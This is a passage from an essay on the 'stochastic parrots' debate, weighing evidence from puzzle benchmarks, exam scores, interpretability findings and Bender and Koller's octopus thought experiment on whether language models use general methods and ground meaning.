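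*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) instead made puzzles longer. Its best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One short procedure solves it for any number of disks. To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the nine on top of it. The player moves the nine by the same procedure, and so on down to one disk. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

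The researchers compared reasoning models with versions that answered directly. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. The direct versions did better on simple puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on moderately complex ones. Both kinds failed on the most complex puzzles, however much computing they could use. A model that applied the general procedure perfectly would not have failed just because the puzzle had more disks, so this result seems to support the view that the models follow no method.

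A model's sudden collapse on larger puzzles is weaker evidence than it seems, because a good but slightly unreliable method would produce the same pattern as the answers got longer. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) calculates how solution length grows in such puzzles and how errors accumulate. When the task is to move blocks between stacks, the number of moves grows in proportion to the number of blocks. A puzzle with *N* jumping checkers of each colour takes (*N* + 1)² − 1 moves, or 120 for *N* = 10. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves slightly more than doubles with each added disk. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, it completes 120 moves without an error 89 percent of the time, but it completes the 1,023 moves needed for 10 disks only 36 percent of the time. With 12 disks, which take 4,095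 moves, its success rate is below 2 percent.

At some point, the answer also becomes too long to write. Solving the puzzle with twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves, and at ten tokens per move, a model would need more than ten million tokens to list them. Failing to do so is weak evidence about whether the model knows the procedure. A better test would be to ask it for a program that prints the moves, or for the next move from a position in the middle of the puzzle.

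*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out a more basic flaw in the original experiments, which included starting positions that have no solution. In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. No list of moves can solve an impossible position, so a model's failure on one should not count against it.

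The same reply describes one result that is harder to explain by length. When puzzles got too hard, the models used far fewer tokens. A model carrying out a long procedure with occasional slips should have kept writing. The reply suggests that the models implicitly recognized that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. That seems possible, but we can't tell from the token count alone whether a model had a method and stopped using it or never had one for puzzles of that size.

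These models date from early 2025, so we can't infer from their failures where current models would fail. For any model, a breakdown on longer problems is evidence that it lacks a general procedure only if the problems are solvable, the answer fits within the model's output limit, and the failures exceed what occasional slips would produce.

### Correct answers and luck

Exams with answers that are hard to guess are the best test of Bender's remark, taken literally, that correct output is "just by chance". In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who picked numbers at random would get about one problem in 1,000 right. According to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Qwen3-32B, which is no longer among the strongest models, scored 81.4 percent on the 2024 competition in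 thinking mode, far more than luck could plausibly produce.

Multiple-choice tests show the same effect less dramatically. On GPQA, a four-option, graduate-level science test where guessing scores 25 percent, Qwen3-32B scored 54.6 percent without thinking and 68.4 percent with it. Both scores come from the same weights, so the improvement must come from the steps the model writes before it answers.

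Even with luck ruled out, the model could have reached its correct answers in several ways. The 2024 AIME problems and their solutions are on the web, and Qwen3's training text extends into 2025, so some of the answers could come from memory. A model could also use a set of heuristics, much as the two rough paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku give exact sums of two-digit numbers. Or it could produce likely text that is often true, as on the charitable reading of Bender's remark. All three explanations predict scores far above chance.

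Problems written after a model's training would rule out memory of those particular answers, though not memory of similar problems. Distinguishing the other explanations requires looking at which questions the model gets wrong. In the study by Prabhakar and colleagues, GPT-4 decoded an average of 32 percent of the shift ciphers when it wrote out its steps. A model that had memorized eight of the 25 shifts and failed completely on the other 17 would have the same average. Only the pattern of results across shifts and words showed that GPT-4 was not doing this.

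## Whether the findings refute the claim or qualify it

Written out in full, the argument that these findings refute the 2021 sentence has five steps:

1. A system that stitches text together haphazardly has no general method for producing it.
2. Some language models do use general methods. For example, when researchers edited the board inside an Othello network, its moves changed to fit the new board, and Qwen3-32B occasionally produced a perfect translation into an invented language.
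3. These models therefore don't stitch text together haphazardly.
4. According to the 2021 sentence, a language model is a system that does.
5. The sentence is therefore false.

The weak point is the statement that "a language model is a system" of this kind, because English sentences of this form are ambiguous. "A triangle is a shape with three sides" covers every triangle, so a single exception would refute it, whereas "A dog is an animal with four legs" is about dogs in general and is not refuted by a dog with three.

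If the 2021 sentence is like the one about triangles and allows no exceptions, the Othello network is enough to refute it. That network counts as a language model under the 2021 paper's definition, which covers any system trained to predict a token from its context. If the sentence is like the one about dogs and describes what is usual, a few examples can't refute it. We would need to know how often models use a method when they write ordinary text, which nobody has measured. Attribution graphs gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts researchers tried. The paper's reasoning fits the triangle reading better, since it relies on how all language models are trained, not on a survey of what they usually do.

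The same ambiguity applies to a single model's answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday, but this is not evidence about how it adds numbers.

Even on the strict reading, the argument contradicts only the word "haphazardly" in the 2021 sentence, if that means joining pieces case by case. The argument is consistent with "probabilistic information about how they combine", because the networks learned their methods from the statistics of their training data and still produce a probability for each token. Strictly speaking, a description with one false part is false, but someone could delete "haphazardly" and keep the rest of the sentence, including the claim that models work "without any reference to meaning".

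### From "statistical" to "haphazard"

Some critics of language models argue in the other direction, that a model can't have much structure because it learns from the statistics of text and produces probabilities. We can test this inference on a program that writes nested brackets. The program starts with one pair and, with probability 0.4, puts another pair inside it. It repeats this step for each new pair and stops the first time it doesn't add one. It therefore writes () with probability 0.6, (()) with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and ((())) with probability 0.096. The depth of the nesting is random, but every bracket that opens also closes.

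Now suppose we train a trigram model on a huge number of these strings. It sees only the last two symbols, so it can't keep track of how many brackets are still open. After two closing brackets, it adds another with a probability of 0.4 and stops with a probability of 0.6, whatever came earlier. The number of closing brackets in its output is therefore independent of the number of opening ones, and the chance that they match is

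0.6² + 0.24² + 0.096² + … = 0.36 / 0.84 ≈ 0.43

Both programs are statistical and use random numbers, but the first always closes its brackets, while the trigram model gets them wrong more than half the time. So we can't tell which of the two a language model resembles just from knowing that it is statistical.

The first program is a simple case of a probabilistic grammar, which assigns probabilities to rules for building sentences. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, use such grammars to answer linguists who dismiss language models. Bolhuis and colleagues, for example, call the models "useless for linguistics", partly because they are probabilistic. Futrell and Mahowald call the underlying mistake the "String Statistics Strawman". The argument is that models learn from strings of words, and simple Markov models have long been known to fail to capture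 grammar, so today's models must fail too. They compare this to arguing that people can represent only sounds because they learn language from sounds.

Futrell and Mahowald also cite a case in which the way a network was trained affected which rule it learned. To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker has to move "will" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "can the dog that swim will bark". They report that researchers in 2018 found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues also used statistical learning, on the same data but with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

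Futrell and Mahowald accept that whether a particular model has learned such structure is an empirical question. The statistics don't settle it either way.

### Low-level descriptions

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for cases where critics conclude that a system lacks some ability simply because they can describe its workings in simpler, less impressive terms. "It only predicts the next token" is a common example. The same reasoning would imply that a chess computer can't find a checkmate because it only moves electric charges around its circuits.

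Their warning doesn't apply to every low-level description, because some imply a limit on what the system can do. A system that predicts each symbol from only the last two can't close nested brackets reliably, however well we train it. "It predicts the next token" implies no such limit, because it leaves open what the system computes before predicting. Whether the 2021 sentence commits the fallacy therefore depends on how we read "stitching". If it only means that the output appears one token at a time, it implies little about what a model can do. If it means that the model joins remembered sequences, that would be a limit, but showing that a model works this way requires evidence from inside it.

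Millière also hopes that research on the internal workings of models will show "which algorithms statistical learners converge on" when they solve linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald share his interest but think a distributed system such as a large network is unlikely to contain anything that looks exactly like a textbook algorithm. They point out that brains don't contain neat algorithms either, so anyone who required an exact circuit as proof of linguistic ability would have to deny that people have it.

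The research on addition supports caution. Three groups looked inside large models to see how they add. One found a set of heuristics, another found that the model represents numbers as a helix, and the third found two parallel paths. If this is typical, both the claim that models "use general methods" and the claim that they don't will often be only partly true.

*Language Models Model Language* (2025) accepts that models are statistical but denies that this is a defect. It draws on the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined a language as everything that people say and write in it and considered frequency of use its most important principle. On this view, a model that has learned how often words are used together has learned something central to language. This is a useful answer to linguists who treat frequency as noise, but it settles the dispute with Bender by definition. If a language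 is everything people have said and written, a model doesn't need access to anything outside it. Bender would reject Mańczak's definition, because she defines a language as a pairing of forms with meanings.

### A description or a hypothesis

In May 2026, Bender replied to her critics in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a Medium post. She says that the phrase "stochastic parrots" is a description of language models, not an empirical hypothesis about them, and that the word "stochastic" already allows for new output.

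She is right about new output, since even the trigram model trained on Jane Austen wrote new sentences. In another explanation, one of the 2021 paper's authors similarly says that language models are not designed to play back text word for word and instead parrot "smaller spans" of it. Writing original sentences therefore doesn't show that models aren't parrots.

Her other point is less convincing, because a description can be wrong. "A pocket calculator looks up sums in a stored table" is a description, and an engineer could show that it is false by opening the calculator. Calling the phrase a metaphor, as Bender, Costello and colleagues do in a 2025 journal interview, is a better defence, because a metaphor can be apt or misleading without being true or false. But most of the 2021 passage is literal, including the statement that text from a language model is not grounded in "any model of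 the world".

The paper also argues that the text can't have been grounded in these things, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine is unable to share thoughts. This is a reasonable argument about communicative intent but a poor one about models of the world, since a network might build such a model simply because it helps with prediction. The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, which have nothing to do with sharing thoughts, yet it used an internal board to choose its output.

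Salvaggio (2026), who went through the passage line by line in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, defends a weaker version of the claim. He allows that a language model might have a model of "its own" closed world, built from its training text. In his view, this model represents how people talk, including their biases and omissions, and not the state of the world. A chatbot that can look up whether a train has left is more useful, he argues, but it receives the train's status as more text, so little changes at the level of meaning.

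This version is easier to defend than the original, but it drops the word "any". If researchers can replace Claude's internal representation of a spider with that of an ant and the answer changes to match, the answer depends on how Claude represents the animal and not just on the wording of the question. Salvaggio could say that the representation comes from what people have written about animals. That is true, but it doesn't show that the representation is missing or inaccurate. Most people also know about the moons of Jupiter only from what others have written or shown them.

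Some of Bender's statements about language models don't depend on the result of any experiment. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system "intelligent". In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender answers the suggestion that people are stochastic parrots too. She says that people do reuse phrases they have heard, but because the phrases are meaningful to them and they want to communicate. Her remark in a 2024 lecture that correct output is "just by chance", however, can be tested, because it predicts how often a model should be right. Her reply therefore works for the first two statements but not for this one.

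### Seven claims under one label

People have long disagreed about what the phrase asserts. The LessWrong essay that separates seven "parrot" claims argues that nobody has managed to refute the argument because it was never a single argument. The essay names each claim and gives a verdict on it.

| Claim | What it says about language models | The essay's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only follow transition frequencies between symbols | Refuted |
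| Unreasoning | They lack the internal operations that reasoning requires | Hard to defend as a blanket claim |
| Optimization artifact | Their apparent skill is a surface pattern that breaks down on unfamiliar inputs | Weakened |
| Frozen knowledge | They can't update beliefs, because their weights are fixed | Refuted |
| Social normative | They can't take responsibility for what they say, so they don't really reason | Survives if reasoning requires responsibility |
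| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Refuted if it is an empirical claim |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness or some other ingredient that no computer could have | Beyond the reach of evidence |

According to the essay, people with incompatible views can all repeat the phrase, and a critic who loses the argument about one claim can switch to another without saying so. The complaint is fair, but the critics' opponents can also switch claims. They can refute the Markovian claim, which few people defend for large models, and then announce that language models are not parrots.

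The findings about methods bear mainly on the first three claims. They count strongly against the Markovian claim if its states are short runs of words, and quite strongly against a blanket denial that models have the right internal operations. The evidence on the optimization-artifact claim is more mixed. GPT-4 followed a cipher's rule, but far more reliably when the answer was a common word, which is the kind of brittleness we would expect if the claim were true. According to the essay, the argument from brittleness is weakening as models improve, which seems right.

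A commenter noticed that the list leaves out what may be the most important claim, that words in a language model have no connection to the things they refer to. Bender made that argument a year before the parrot paper.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts sending the replies itself.

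The octopus does well at small talk. Then the person on the island describes how to build a catapult for coconuts and asks how well it works. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so the best it can do is send a vague, encouraging reply. Later a bear attacks and the person asks how to use some sticks as a defence, but the octopus has no useful answer.

The argument behind the story depends on a definition of meaning. The blogger segyges points out in *polly wants a better argument* that Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, and that those intents must be about something "external to language". The cable carries only expressions, so Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't learn this relation, and that a language model trained only on text can't either. Bender still held this view in 2026, when she said in El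 País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many contexts.

Finding order inside a language model doesn't answer this argument, because Bender and Koller allowed the octopus to have order in its head. They made it as clever as they could, so it could sort words into nouns and verbs, keep track of who was speaking, and use a general procedure for turning questions into answers. If a biologist dissected it and found a circuit for each of these tasks, Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus still didn't know what a coconut was. The circuits refute the claim that a model has no method, but Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

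The argument is popular enough in university courses that *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024) offers lecturers counterarguments to discuss with students. I think the best answer is that text carries more information about the world than the story implies.

Suppose the messages mention ten places on one of the islands and, over the years, give the distance between each pair. The octopus can draw a map from these 45 distances. Ten names can be matched with ten real places in 3,628,800 ways, but unless the places are arranged symmetrically, only one of these fits all the distances. The messages therefore determine which place each name refers to, even though nobody ever pointed out a place to the octopus. Someone with an aerial photograph of the island could use the octopus's map to label the places correctly, without asking anyone what the names refer to.

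Language contains many such relations. A bear is larger than a dog, lives in forests, eats fish and can outrun a person, and few other things fit all of these descriptions. If the text contains enough of these relations and the model has learned them, there may be only one way to match its internal representations to the world.

Bender and Koller could reply that the person with the photograph made the connection, while the octopus still had only names and numbers. This is a good reply if knowing what a word means requires contact with the thing itself. But it is a smaller claim than the original, because the octopus would now have information about which things the words refer to and would lack only a link between its map and the island. A few labelled photographs might supply that link. The evidence that such a match exists for whole languages is incomplete. The Othello models whose internal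 boards matched one another had all learned from lists of moves, so that experiment compared their maps only with one another.

The story also predicts failures, and those predictions have held up poorly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 on prompts of this kind and claimed that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". Llama 3 8B can subtract 68 from 226, and researchers have found most of the neurons it uses to do so. The predictions may have failed partly because the octopus overheard only two people chatting, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides, building instructions and arithmetic textbooks. A model therefore doesn't need to have encountered a bear to give a useful answer about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller can accept all this and still hold that useful answers are not understanding, but their argument would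 then rest on their definition of meaning rather than on the octopus's failure to help.

The argument also applies only to models trained on text alone. Bender has conceded that models trained on both images and text are a different case. This matters because, as Futrell and Mahowald note, many current models have visual components and can represent pictures and words in the same space of numbers. For words such as "bear" and "coconut", pictures seem to provide at least some of what the octopus was missing. They help much less with words like "promise" or "tomorrow", and they don't show what a speaker intended.

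### Which systems the claim covers

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as Shmargaret Shmitchell, has limited its scope in another way. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, distinguishes language models from whole AI systems, which she doesn't count as stochastic parrots. A chatbot may combine a model with a search engine, a calculator and programs that check its work. She also says the phrase was meant to expose the mistake people make when they associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that the model is intelligent.

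Her distinction rules out some supposed refutations. If a chatbot multiplies two long numbers by running a program, its answer doesn't show that the language model has a procedure for multiplication. Salvaggio drew a similar distinction in *on flocks*, where he called systems of several agents "stochastic flocks" instead of "parrots". But most of the evidence still stands. The circuits for addition and rhyme are inside the models, and Qwen3-32B had no calculator or search engine when it translated the invented languages. That evidence also doesn't rest on the mistake Mitchell describes, because nobody inferred a circuit from the fluency of a model's sentences.

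The 2021 paper defined language models by their training to predict tokens, but today's chatbots have also had a great deal of post-training. On a narrow reading, they are no longer language models in the paper's sense, so nothing they do could refute its claim. Bender hasn't relied on that reading, since she has applied the same sentence to ChatGPT.

Attributing the methods to post-training also wouldn't defend the claim that prediction alone can't produce one, because the Othello networks and the small networks that learned hidden Markov models had no post-training. The evidence from large models' output depends more on post-training. In the experiments with invented languages, the only model without it was Llama-3-70B, which did poorly. That doesn't prove that Llama-3-70B lacked the methods, since a model trained only to continue text may not treat a prompt as an instruction to follow.

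Whether post-training changes anything about meaning depends on what it rewards. Bender and Koller gave a second thought experiment, in which a model learns from all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees sample inputs and outputs or a program being run. They argued that it couldn't learn what the programs do. Developers now train models on programming tasks by running the code that the model writes and rewarding it if the code passes a set of tests. The reward depends on what the program does, which is the kind of information the thought experiment left out, so the argument from form alone no longer applies to code. Some of that information was probably available before post-training too, because public code includes many tests that state the correct output.

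Training on people's preferences links a model to the world more weakly. A rater who knows something about bears will tend to prefer the better of two answers about them, so the ratings contain some information about bears. They also reflect what sounds good to raters who know nothing about the subject. Bender is right that chatbot output is likely to score well with raters, but it doesn't follow that the ratings are unrelated to the truth.

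Preference training is also relevant to the paper's claim that the text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this part of the passage the hardest to accept, because an industry now adjusts the text to an imagined reader, though he still doesn't believe that the model imagines anyone. Futrell and Mahowald expect training with feedback, other agents or practical tasks to bring models closer to the way people use language, and they suggest that an agent may need goals to help a user write working code. If so, whether such agents have communicative intent, which the paper denies, would become partly an empirical question. The same would not be true of the paper's demand that someone be accountable for the truth of the text, because a company can decline responsibility for a chatbot however it was trained.
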